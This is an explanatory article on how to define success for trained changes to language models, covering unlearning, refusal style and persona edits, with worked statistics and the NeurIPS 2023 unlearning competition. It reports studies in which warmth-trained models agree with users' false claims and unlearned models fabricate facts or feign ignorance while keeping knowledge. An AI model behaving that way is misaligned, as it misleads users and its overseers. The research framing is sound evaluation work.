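# Defining success for behaviour changes that have no single correct output

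## What does it mean for a behaviour change to have no single correct output?

A trained change is a deliberate change to a language model's behaviour, made by further training. Developers make such changes to remove knowledge a model should not have, alter how it declines requests, or give it a different manner. If a developer trains a model to do long division, they can check its answers against the correct quotients. Many other changes have no single correct output. If a developer wants a model to refuse more politely, for example, thousands of differently worded refusals would do. The developer then has to define success in some other way, and the definition they choose determines which failures they will find.

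### How a language model produces a response

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the book's example, a model with a vocabulary of only four words continues the phrase "So long and thanks for" by giving "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce longer text, a program picks one word, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again. The starting text is called the prompt, and the added text is called the response.

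There are two basic ways to pick the next word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, here "all", so the same prompt should yield the same response. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that some variation can remain in practice because of hardware and implementation details. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" turns up in about a third of runs. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, describes sampling as the usual practice, since greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable word. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while a temperature of 10 makes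 the four words almost equally likely.

The probability of a response is the product of its word probabilities, and the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt make up the model's output distribution for that prompt. These products soon become tiny, so researchers use the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the word probabilities. In the example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then "the" a probability of 0.77, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and a log-likelihood of about −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. A value nearer zero means the response is more expected. Each further word lowers the total, so researchers need to average per word to compare long and short texts fairly.

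The greedy response can be very rare under sampling. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a case where the most likely word has a probability of 0.45 at every step. Sampling ten steps then reproduces the greedy choices about 3 times in 10,000 (0.45 to the tenth power). This matters when someone tests a model by reading a single greedy response. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,024 sampled responses to a harmful query. In every model tested, the sampled responses were on average significantly more toxic than greedy decoding had suggested. Reading a few samples is not much more reliable. If 2% of a model's responses to some prompt are bad, ten samples will all look fine about 82% of the time.

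Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words in an enormous body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of instructions and responses, preference alignment uses pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one, and a last stage of reinforcement learning uses problems with checkable answers. A developer who wants to change the model's behaviour through training continues from there with new data, which makes some responses more probable and others less. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, this training can also have side effects, which are unintended changes in the probabilities of responses to prompts the developer never considered.

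### Acceptable sets and scope

Forgetting, refusal style and persona are the three kinds of change that recur in this subject. For forgetting, suppose a publisher has a novel withdrawn from a model's training data, and a user then asks the model how the novel ends. The model might say that it does not know, ask what the book is about, or guess wrongly. For refusal style, Jurafsky and Martin illustrate preference alignment with the prompt "How can I embezzle money?" In their example, the preferred response says that embezzling is a felony and declines, while the rejected one begins with fake expense reports. A developer might also want refusals to suggest something lawful. A persona edit changes the model's manner or character. If a user asks "I failed my driving test again, should I give up?", a model with a newly encouraging persona could console the user, joke or recommend an instructor,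 briefly or at length.

A little notation makes the common problem plain. Let *x* be a prompt, and let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the model's output distributions on that prompt before and after training. The acceptable set *A*(*x*) contains all the responses to *x* that would count as fulfilling the intended change. The scope is the set of prompts on which the developer wants behaviour to change. Success then has two conditions:

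- For every prompt in scope, a response drawn from *p*₁ falls in *A*(*x*) with probability at least 1 − *ε*.
- For every prompt out of scope, the distance between *p*₁ and *p*₀ is at most *δ*.

Here *ε* is the failure rate the developer will tolerate, and *δ* is the limit on change elsewhere. An answer key is the special case in which *A*(*x*) has one member.

Work on hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods, uses the same construction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) divides the plausible responses to each prompt into a valid set and an erroneous set, and defines a model's error rate as the probability that it produces an erroneous response. Even a question about someone's birthday has two valid responses under this division, the right date and "I don't know".

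The set of acceptable outputs can be hard to write down. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination research, defines a set of canonical responses to each query, with one member for some well-defined queries and several for open-ended ones. The survey acknowledges that this definition has the drawback of excluding responses that mean the same as a canonical one but use different words. A usable set therefore needs a rule for membership, and applying the rule requires a judgement about meaning.

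People may disagree about that rule. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that acceptability can depend on who is asking, for instance a product manager or a technical lead. Zheng and colleagues add that developers often state what they want only in high-level terms, such as "helpful" or "harmless", which are hard to turn into exact checks. It can be just as unclear where the change should apply. A developer who asks for a warmer assistant may not have decided whether it should also be warmer when answering questions about drug doses.

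### When every response is acceptable and the change still fails

The first condition applies to each response separately, so a model can meet it while behaving in a way nobody wanted. Suppose the developer of the encouraging persona finds that the model now answers every setback, from a failed driving test to a lost job, with the same two kind sentences. Each reply would pass on its own, but a user who came back a second time would immediately notice the repetition.

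Kalai and colleagues describe two extreme cases of a model that makes no errors. One model always outputs "I don't know", assuming that counts as valid, and the other recites random passages from an error-free training set. Both fail at the basic task of a language model, which is to match the distribution of language.

This narrowing is usually called mode collapse, and milder forms of it are common in ordinary training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 family of models, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, and measures the variety of responses from 13 models on 15 tasks. How much a training method reduced variety depended on the data used with it. The loss was in the models' parameters, and step-by-step reasoning before answering did not account for it. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares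 base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions by sorting generated stories into categories by meaning and measuring how evenly the stories are spread across them. Among the instruction-tuned models, larger ones generally produced less varied stories. In the Llama family, variety stayed roughly constant across model sizes when the prompt asked for several different stories at once.

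A score that grades responses one at a time cannot detect a loss of diversity across them. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

A full definition of success may therefore need a third condition, on how the model spreads its probability within the acceptable set. How strict this condition should be depends on the change. A fixed formula may be right for refusing to help with a poisoning, but storytelling needs variety. In theory, we also shouldn't expect a model to achieve both perfect validity and full variety. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

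### The oracle problem and four ways round it

Software testers faced a version of this difficulty long before language models. A test oracle is the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing a system's desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function returns "false" for 1900, and a tester can confirm this only if they already know that a century year must be divisible by 400 to be a leap year. For most real programs, nobody has the correct answers in advance, and working them out takes a lot of work.

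The problem is worse when the change is trained into a model. Whether 1900 was a leap year is a fact that somebody can look up, but there is no single correct way to console someone who failed a driving test, so no procedure can find one. Huo and colleagues call correctness in such systems "distributional rather than point-valued".

Testers who lack a complete oracle have long used partial ones. For example, they check that any year reported as a leap year is divisible by 4, or they run two programs that should agree and investigate any differences. Mughal and Bilal, who reviewed 83 studies of oracles built with language models, recommend asking what one could cite to defend such an oracle's verdict. They found that just over half of the studies used no specification of the intended behaviour to reach a verdict.

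There are four main ways to define success for a trained change, and each gives a different answer to Mughal and Bilal's question. The first is comparison with a reference model, which takes a second model's behaviour as the standard. For forgetting, the reference is usually a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and the change succeeds if the two models behave alike. The second is a distributional test, which uses statistics on samples or likelihoods to decide whether two output distributions differ, or whether they are close enough by a margin fixed in advance. A developer can use one test to show that behaviour changed inside the scope and another to show that it stayed the same outside. The third is a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading a response. The grader can be a person but is often a second language model, known as an LLM judge, and the verdict depends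 on the criteria and how well the judge applies them. The fourth is a behavioural invariant, a relation between outputs that must hold whatever the individual outputs are. For example, a paraphrased question should get an answer with the same meaning as the original. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, which *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) recommends for language models because it needs no labelled answers.

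### An invented example: the warm reply

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to be warmer. A user then writes that a cold has made a miserable week worse, but that some leftover antibiotics should cure the cold. Before the change, the assistant would have replied flatly that antibiotics do not work on colds because colds are viral. Now it sympathises, agrees that the antibiotics will work and wishes the user a quick recovery, so the reply is as warm as the developer wanted but endorses a false claim.

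Comparing the warm model with the original would show a large difference on this prompt, but also on every reply that was successfully made warmer, so the bad reply would not stand out. The developer could instead compare it with a second warm model trained on the same data. But if the data had taught both models to agree with unhappy users, their replies would match and the developer would miss the error.

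A distributional test on the full text of the replies has much the same weakness, because it would only confirm that the replies have changed, as the developer intended. A narrower test, such as counting the replies that endorse the claim, does better, but someone has to think of it first. Suppose the developer draws 200 replies to this prompt from each model and finds that 2 from the original and 24 from the warm version endorse the claim. Chance alone would hardly ever produce such a gap.

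With a rubric, the reply's score depends on which criteria are included. The reply would get full marks on criteria such as "acknowledges the user's feelings" and "avoids curt phrasing". It would fail if the rubric also required it to correct false claims, provided the judge knew the facts about antibiotics.

The invariant that would help here is that a user's mood and stated beliefs must not change the factual content of the answer. The developer asks plainly whether antibiotics cure colds and compares the answer with the reply to the unhappy user. If the first answer is "no" and the second is "yes", the invariant is violated, and the developer can see this without knowing any medicine. If training had left the assistant saying "yes" to both, the invariant would hold and the error would go unnoticed. All four definitions can therefore fail to flag the reply, and three of them flag it only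 if the developer has already considered that warmth might reduce accuracy. The comparison with a reference model needs a score for factual content, which takes the same foresight.

Something very similar happens in real models. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models on replies rewritten to be warmer while aiming to keep the same content. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, and the warm one agrees. When users stated false beliefs, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The researchers could measure this because they chose questions with verifiable answers, so part of the scope had an answer key even though warmth itself has none. The warm models scored about as well as the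 originals on two standard benchmarks, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for mathematics, except that one small model's MMLU score dropped. A developer who checked only those benchmarks would therefore have approved most of the five models.

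## What should a model say after it has forgotten something?

An instruction to forget something does not specify which replies are acceptable afterwards. The publisher of the withdrawn novel may want the model to lose whatever it learned from the text of the book, to know nothing about the book at all, or only to stop telling people the ending. If a user then asks how the novel ends and the model answers correctly, that could be fine under the first request, because the training data may still contain reviews that give the ending away, but it is a failure under the other two.

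### Forgetting examples and forgetting a concept

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two separate problems. They call the first "untraining", which means removing the influence of the particular examples in the forget set. Its reference model is the retrained model, which has seen only the retain set. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. The forget set is then only a sample of what must be removed, and the reference model is one that never trained on any example of the concept, including those outside the forget set.

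Their example is a training set of circles, stars and other shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because it can learn about circles from the others in the training data. It gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star", it gets every circle and star wrong and the other shapes right.

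How much untraining changes a model depends largely on memorisation, which researchers measure by comparing models trained with and without an example:

memorisation of example *i* = P(correct on *i* after training with *i*) − P(correct on *i* after training without *i*)

A cat photograph mislabelled "chair" scores high, because a model will call it a chair only if it trained on that photograph. An ordinary cat photograph with the right label scores close to zero, because other photographs have the same effect on the model. If every example in the forget set scores close to zero, the retrained model behaves much like the original, so the right way to untrain the examples is to leave the model as it is. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single example, produces this situation by design. If someone asks a developer to delete their one review of a bestseller,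 the model may therefore answer every question about the book as before. The developer will have done all that untraining requires, although unlearning the bestseller itself would take a large change to the model.

A test made for one problem can mislead on the other. A membership inference attack tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. Failure on the forget set is evidence of untraining, but the model may still have learned the concept from other examples. Triantafillou and colleagues also point to work by Goel and others on corrupted training data, where methods designed for untraining failed badly when the forget set held only the corrupted data that had been found.

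The paper acknowledges a separate difficulty with the definition of unlearning. In practice, developers may be unable to list every training example of a concept, and a few examples do not determine which concept is meant. For example, two circles and a star could represent all shapes or a narrower concept.

### Deleting data and setting a policy

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deletion defined by a dataset, where the forget set is precisely specified and the retrained model is the standard. Triantafillou and colleagues call this untraining, so readers have to check which problem a paper means by "unlearning". Yoon and colleagues argue that most other requests to forget depend on a policy decision about what the model may say, which the training data cannot settle.

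Their examples show how much there is to decide. If a model should forget that Paris is the capital of France, should it also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital? "Forget Stephen King" could cover the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the adaptations. A rule against helping with bombs could block only step-by-step instructions, or also a lot of chemistry.

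A request to delete training data and a policy against giving certain information can call for opposite replies. If information in the forget set also appears in the retain set, a model retrained without the forget set will still give it, so a model that has properly deleted the forget set should give it too. A policy can forbid the answer wherever the information came from. Deletion can also require more than refusal. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions written by another company's model. The developer could make the model refuse those particular problems. But if the solutions made it better at mathematics in general, the retrained model would lack that improvement, and the changed model should lose it too.

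They apply the distinction to two widely used benchmarks. RWKU tests whether a model has forgotten famous people, using fill-in-the-blank items, direct questions, adversarial prompts and membership inference attacks. It has no retrained model for comparison, so in their view it measures how robustly a method suppresses knowledge. WMDP consists of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a method scores well when the model's accuracy falls. They read WMDP as a measure of suppressed capability because there is no well-defined set of training documents to delete. Triantafillou and colleagues count the same work as unlearning in their sense, though the reference model would have to be trained on a corpus with all such knowledge removed.

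Even as measures of suppression, such benchmarks depend on how the questions are asked. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) rescored several methods on RWKU with up to nine paraphrases of each question, asked both alone and after some unrelated questions and answers. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. After unlearning with gradient difference, a common method, a model answered 0% of RWKU's own questions correctly, but scored 22.1% under the stricter rule.

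Neither benchmark's main accuracy score specifies what the model should say instead of the right answer, so a refusal, an invented fact and a string of nonsense all count as forgetting.

### The case for guessing and the case for "I don't know"

The argument for accepting a plausible guess is that the retrained model might guess too. A model that has never seen anything about a person may still invent a birthplace and a career for them when asked. Under dataset-defined deletion, the changed model may do the same. Yoon and colleagues accept that such inventions can be undesirable, but regard them as an expected consequence of removing information. For them, the test is whether the changed model behaves like the retrained one. A developer who wants it to admit ignorance instead is adding a policy to the deletion, and should evaluate that policy separately.

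Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) take the opposite side in *Unlearners Can Lie*. They call a model dishonest about forgotten material if it confidently reconstructs that material, invents a substitute, or says it doesn't know but abandons that answer when the user rephrases or asks again. One of their examples is Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from sale because of severe cardiovascular risks. After training with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal representation of the forget set, the model gave a fabricated description of the drug. "I don't know" would be a better answer for someone who had found an old packet. Gu and colleagues also reject deliberate substitution, because an invented fact misleads the user more than an admission of ignorance does.

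Singh and colleagues add a practical argument for a fixed refusal. Many methods train a model only to move away from its old answer, without specifying a new one, so the model tends to output random tokens. A fixed refusal gives the model a specific output to learn.

The two sides sometimes agree. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid answer to a factual question, and developers can train models to give it when asked about unfamiliar names. A retrained model that had learned to do this would give that answer about the deleted person, so both sides would accept the same reply. They disagree when the retrained model would make up an answer.

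### What models say after forgetting

An experiment on invented authors shows how often each kind of reply occurs. It uses the *R-TOFU* benchmark (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025), which has 20 questions about each of 200 authors. The benchmark is meant for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *R-TOFU* reports that a model could appear to have forgotten an author and still reveal the facts when forced to skip or shorten its reasoning.

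In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) trained models on this material and then tried to remove up to a tenth of the authors. Their method, also called REDaCT, does not change the model's parameters. A small classifier checks the reasoning sentence by sentence. At the first sentence that leaks a forgotten fact, the program cuts the text and inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal. All five methods they compared it with change the parameters. Three make the forget-set text less probable, preference optimisation trains the model on "I don't know" replies, and R²MU moves the internal representation of the reasoning towards random vectors.

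An LLM judge first decided whether each answer leaked the forgotten fact. It then sorted the remaining answers into fabrications, coherent refusals and collapse, meaning incoherent text. The published rates are shares of the non-leaking answers only, which makes it hard to see how common each outcome was overall. Multiplied out for the largest forget set and the Llama-based model, they give these counts for 400 questions:

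| Method | Leaked | Fabricated | Refused coherently | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 324 | 72 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient difference | 359 | 39 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for other changes | 308 | 85 | 3 | 4 |
| Preference optimisation | 334 | 26 | 28 | 12 |
| R²MU | 0 | 1 | 2 | 397 |
| REDaCT | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

When the three methods based on gradient ascent did stop a leak, the model nearly always made something up. Preference optimisation produced only 28 refusals, even though it trains the model to refuse. R²MU leaked nothing because the model had stopped writing legible answers, yet it would tie with REDaCT on a score that counts only leaks.

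The authors in this benchmark are fictional, so the fabrications hurt nobody. If a real person had asked a company to remove their data, the same behaviour would replace true statements about them with false ones, probably leaving them worse off than before. This is the most serious objection to guessing, especially for privacy requests.

REDaCT achieves a perfect refusal rate but leaves the facts in the model's parameters. Maccoby and Wang acknowledge this when they call the method a mitigation at inference time rather than deletion. Anyone who obtained the model and ran it without the classifier could extract the facts. The method therefore suits a company that wants its own service to stop disclosing something, but it would not satisfy a request to delete that information.

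### Refusals that hide intact knowledge

Training a model to refuse can leave the same gap even when it changes the parameters. Gu and colleagues tested a method that fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions on hazardous biology. The model often refused open questions but still scored well on multiple-choice questions about the same facts. When they applied this training to a model that had already been through RMU, it refused 63% of the questions at first, but only 26% both at first and after a simple follow-up. Their own method, ReVa, trains the model's internal activations towards the state in which it refuses, instead of training it on refusal text. When ReVa was combined with RMU, the model refused 61% of questions at first and 45% both times.

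They also found that a model can choose "I don't know" for reasons unrelated to ignorance. When they added it to multiple-choice questions as a fifth option, E, models trained with gradient-ascent methods picked it often. The same models picked option E about as often when it contained an irrelevant remark about liking the weather in California. When the option's position was shuffled, a model trained with a method called NPO chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the remark 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random choice among five options.

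*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this problem in its definition of success, which it calls honest ignorance. First, when the model has to pick an option, it should not favour the forgotten answer. Nor should it always rank that answer last, since a user could then recover it by taking the lowest-ranked option. Second, in open conversation, the model should say that it lacks the information rather than invent something. Third, it should answer all other questions as before.

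Their method, Forget-Aware Self-Distillation, has a separate part for each condition. The first lowers the probability of only the words that carry the answer, such as the name in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". The second teaches refusal, using a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. The researchers prompt the copy to treat the information as unavailable, and they remove the forgotten answer from its predictions so that the model does not relearn it. The third preserves answers on the retain set by giving the same copy a different prompt.

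They tested the method on models that accept both images and text, training them to forget invented people. The most informative result came from leaving out one part of the method at a time. Without the first part, one model's refusals scored 4.10 out of 5, nearly as good as the full method's 4.42. But when given four options, the model picked the answer it was supposed to have forgotten 50% of the time, compared with 16% under the full method and 25% by chance. Without the second part, refusal quality fell to 1.09, and without the third, the model refused every question about the people it was supposed to remember.

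A score below chance could itself reveal information, because a user could rule out the model's first choice. Chen and colleagues found that guessing among the other three options would be right only 28% of the time. The result was less favourable on the benchmark's separate test questions, where the same model's accuracy fell from 61% to 40%, so it had kept some usable knowledge of the people it was meant to forget.

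### Refusals that spread, and refusals that stand out

Singh and colleagues' method, JensUn, trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about facts it is meant to forget. It does this by reducing the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a bounded measure of how much two distributions differ) between the model's output and that phrase. On the retain set, it keeps the model's output distribution close to the original model's. The researchers tested it on 100 questions about five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials. A small Llama model answered 76% of the questions correctly before training and none afterwards, counting a question as correct if the model got any version of it right.

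The wording of the refusal made little difference to forgetting. With "Don't know that" as the target, the model again got none of the answers right. The quality of its general replies fell slightly more than with "No idea". An LLM judge compared the replies with the original model's and scored them 0.44 for "Don't know that" and 0.48 for "No idea", where 0.5 means equal quality.

Singh and colleagues also checked whether the refusals spread to neighbouring subjects. They asked 400 questions about related events in ten wordings each, and 4.2% of the 4,000 answers were refusals or repeated fragments of one. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions, which neighbour the forgotten Challenger disaster, but 9% for questions close to the Cod Wars. About one question in eight drew a refusal in at least one wording. These questions came from the retain set, so the model had been trained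 to keep its answers to them. Refusals may be more common on neighbouring questions outside that set.

The exact phrase "No idea" never appeared in those 4,000 answers. That is good for the neighbouring questions, but it makes the phrase a marker of the forgotten ones. A user could ask the model about one episode of Icelandic history after another and note which questions get that answer. This hardly matters for a fishing dispute, but it might for a person. If a chatbot talks freely about every surgeon at a hospital except one, users will suspect that somebody had information about that surgeon removed, and may go looking for it. Yoon, Jun and No make the related point that a blanket refusal can score perfectly on forgetting while differing from what the retrained model would say.

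Guessing conceals a deletion better than refusing does, but it produces the falsehoods already described. More varied refusals should help somewhat, and Chen and colleagues chose their training objective so that the model would learn a range of refusals instead of a single template. A developer could also check how the model answers questions about invented people. If it says it has no information about an invented surgeon, the same kind of reply about the real one would be truthful and would not stand out. If it makes up a career for the invented surgeon, the developer has to correct that habit first, because any honest refusal will stand out until then.

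## Can a retrained model serve as the standard of success?

A developer who has to delete data can use a retrained model as a standard that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the replies. To find out how a model should answer questions about the withdrawn novel, the developer could in principle train another model without the novel and ask it the same questions. But the developer still has to decide how close the two models must be and how many of each to compare, and may not be able to afford the retraining.

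### What it means to match a retrained model

The most exact definition borrows from differential privacy. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, call a method (*ε*, *δ*)-unlearning if two inequalities hold for every set *R* of possible models:

- P(retrained model is in *R*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(unlearned model is in *R*) + *δ*
- P(unlearned model is in *R*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(retrained model is in *R*) + *δ*

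Here, an unlearned model is the result of applying the method to the original model. The letters *ε* and *δ* follow the convention in privacy research and no longer stand for the failure rate and the limit on change, as they did earlier.

*R* can be any group of models, such as all those that give the novel's true ending a probability above one half. The number *ε* limits the ratio between the two probabilities. If *ε* is 0.5 and *δ* is zero, the ratio can be at most e^*ε*, or about 1.65, in either direction. So if 20% of retrained models fall in *R*, between 12% and 33% of unlearned models must too. The number *δ* allows for rare exceptions. If *δ* is 0.01, the method may produce a kind of model that retraining never produces, but at most 1% of the time. If both numbers are zero, the method produces every kind of model exactly as often as retraining does, which researchers call exact unlearning.

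The probabilities come from the randomness of training. A model starts from random parameters and sees its data in random order, so a developer who retrains twice on the same data gets two different models. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) measured this difference in image classifiers that had to forget one class of pictures. They trained ten models without the class and one more as a control, then compared the models' internal representations of the forgotten pictures on a scale where 1 means identical. The control averaged 0.80 against the other ten, so we shouldn't expect even a perfect method to score 1. A model changed by the SCRUB method scored 0.52, although it and the control both got 0% of the forgotten pictures right.

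A match between two individual models proves little either. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, point out that each training step uses the average effect of a small batch of examples, and that different batches can have almost the same average effect. A dishonest developer could replace every batch in the training log that contains a deleted example with a nearly equivalent batch that does not, then claim that the unchanged model was trained without that example. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for a procedure, and that outsiders can verify it only by auditing that procedure.

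Comparing distributions answers part of this objection. The forged log shows that training without the example could have produced this model, but not that it would do so as often. But a customer who receives a single finished model still cannot tell which procedure produced it.

### How the NeurIPS competition estimated epsilon

Triantafillou, Kairouz and their co-authors turned the definition into a test for the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The competition ran from September to November 2023 and drew 1,121 teams. The original model sorted photographs of faces into ten age groups. In the scenario, some of the people pictured asked for their data to be deleted. Each team had to write an algorithm that removed the influence of those people's photographs, which made up about 2% of the training set.

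The organisers trained 512 models without the deleted photographs, each with a different random seed. They also ran each team's algorithm 512 times on the original model, which produced the unlearned models. Comparing all the parameters would have been impractical, so they compared outputs. For each deleted photograph, they recorded one number from every retrained and unlearned model, calculated from the probability that the model gave to the correct age group.

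The organisers then attacked the algorithm by guessing from a number whether an unlearned or a retrained model had produced it. One type of attack sets a single threshold and guesses "unlearned" on one side and "retrained" on the other. Another type sets two thresholds and assigns every number between them to whichever group is more tightly clustered. The organisers needed the second type because a single threshold can't separate a narrow cluster from a wide one that surrounds it. They tried many thresholds and kept the most successful attack for each photograph.

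An attack can make two kinds of error. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that it takes for retrained ones, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that it takes for unlearned ones. The organisers estimated *ε* as the larger of two logarithms:

*ε* = max { ln((1 − *δ* − FPR) / FNR), ln((1 − *δ* − FNR) / FPR) }

Suppose an attack has an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.20, and *δ* is 0.01. The first logarithm is ln(0.89 / 0.20) = 1.49 and the second is ln(0.79 / 0.10) = 2.07, so *ε* is 2.07. The same figure follows from the definition. Let *R* be all the models that the attack labels "retrained". It contains 80% of the retrained models and 10% of the unlearned ones, so the first inequality becomes 0.80 ≤ e^*ε* × 0.10 + 0.01. For this to hold, e^*ε* must be at least 7.9, so *ε* must be at least 2.07. If the attack tossed a coin instead, both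 error rates would be 0.5 and *ε* would be about zero.

If an attack made no errors, the organisers set *ε* to infinity. If only one of its two error rates was zero, they discarded the attack because they assumed that 512 models were too few to reveal errors of that type.

The organisers repeated this for every deleted photograph and awarded points that halved with each increase of 0.5 in *ε*. A photograph with an *ε* of 2.07 therefore earned a sixteenth of the points of one with an *ε* below 0.5. They averaged the points and multiplied the average by two ratios of the unlearned models' accuracy to the retrained models' accuracy, one for the retain set and one for new test photographs, so an algorithm could not win by making the classifier much less accurate. Each algorithm also had to complete all 512 runs within eight hours, or about 56 seconds per run, which is roughly a fifth of the time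 needed for retraining.

Several of the leading entries beat published methods on this score. The entry that was best at forgetting was marked down the most for accuracy, probably because it removed 99% of the model's weights. The retrained models still put 85.6% of the deleted photographs in the right age group, because they had learned about ages from other faces. An algorithm that made the classifier fail on every deleted photograph would therefore have been easy to tell apart from retraining.

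### What the test leaves open

A large estimate of *ε* shows that two groups of models differ, but a small one may mean that nobody tried the right attack. The competition also compared outputs on the forget set, while the definition covers the models' parameters.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that this difference matters. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and a second one, the oracle, on the English text only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs almost matched. When they trained both models further on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A model that started from random parameters and imitated the same outputs learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. The bilingual model must therefore have kept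 some of its Korean in its parameters, even though its outputs did not reveal it.

Running every algorithm from a single original model was another weakness. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 original image classifiers for each task and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. For most methods, the results varied more between original models than between runs on the same model. With *I* original models and *J* runs on each, the variance of the average result is:

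(variance between original models + variance between runs / *J*) / *I*

Extra runs on the same original model reduce only the error that comes from variation between runs. For a method called UNSIR, accuracy on the forgotten class had an average variance of 38.6 between original models and 22.9 between runs. A test with one original model therefore has a standard error of at least 6 percentage points, however often the researchers run the method.

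Using more original models makes the test require more computation. The most rigorous version of the competition's procedure repeats the comparison 20 times with 1,024 new models of each kind, which requires over 20,000 retrained models. Versions that need less computation mostly ranked the methods in the same order, although the one used in the competition underrated one of the leading entries. Triantafillou and Kairouz's team acknowledge that an approximate method is pointless if checking it takes more computation than retraining. A developer could test an algorithm once and then use it for many deletions, but only if its performance carries over to new data. When the researchers moved the leading entries to a dataset of handwritten characters with little or no retuning, only some of them still beat the older methods.

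Researchers can also prepare for the comparison before training. *Hubble* (2025) provides pairs of language models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on the same text with extra passages inserted. The ordinary model can serve as the reference for deleting those passages. When three unlearning methods were tested on the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, none matched the ordinary model on the passages while keeping performance elsewhere. Each pair has only one reference model, so researchers cannot use it to measure how much retrained models would differ from one another.

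### Does the order of training make the target impossible?

Developers train language models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the result. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that a common class of methods therefore cannot reproduce the retrained model. The paper calls a method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set. A gradient gives the direction to change the model's parameters to raise or lower its error on some data. The simplest local method is gradient ascent, which follows the gradient to raise the error on the forget set.

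Their proof concerns linear regression with more parameters than data points, so that many different parameter settings fit the data. Training has two stages, on datasets A and B. Each stage fits its own dataset but pays a penalty for moving away from the parameters that the previous stage produced:

error on the current dataset + *μ* × (distance from the previous parameters)²

Because of the penalty, training on A and then B gives different parameters from training on B and then A. Both models then go through the same gradient ascent on the same forget set. Yu and colleagues divide the difference between the two models into a part that affects predictions on the forget set and a part that does not. Gradient ascent does not change the second part, but it multiplies the first at every step. After enough steps, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on new data is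 at least a constant times (1 + *ρ*)^(2*t*), where *t* is the number of steps and *ρ* is a positive number that depends on the step size and the data. If *ρ* were 0.1, this lower bound would grow almost 14,000-fold in 50 steps.

The impossibility follows from the growing gap between the two models. If both were within a squared distance *ε* of the same retrained model, the squared distance between them would be at most 4*ε*. Once it exceeds 4*ε*, at least one of them must be more than *ε* from the retrained model.

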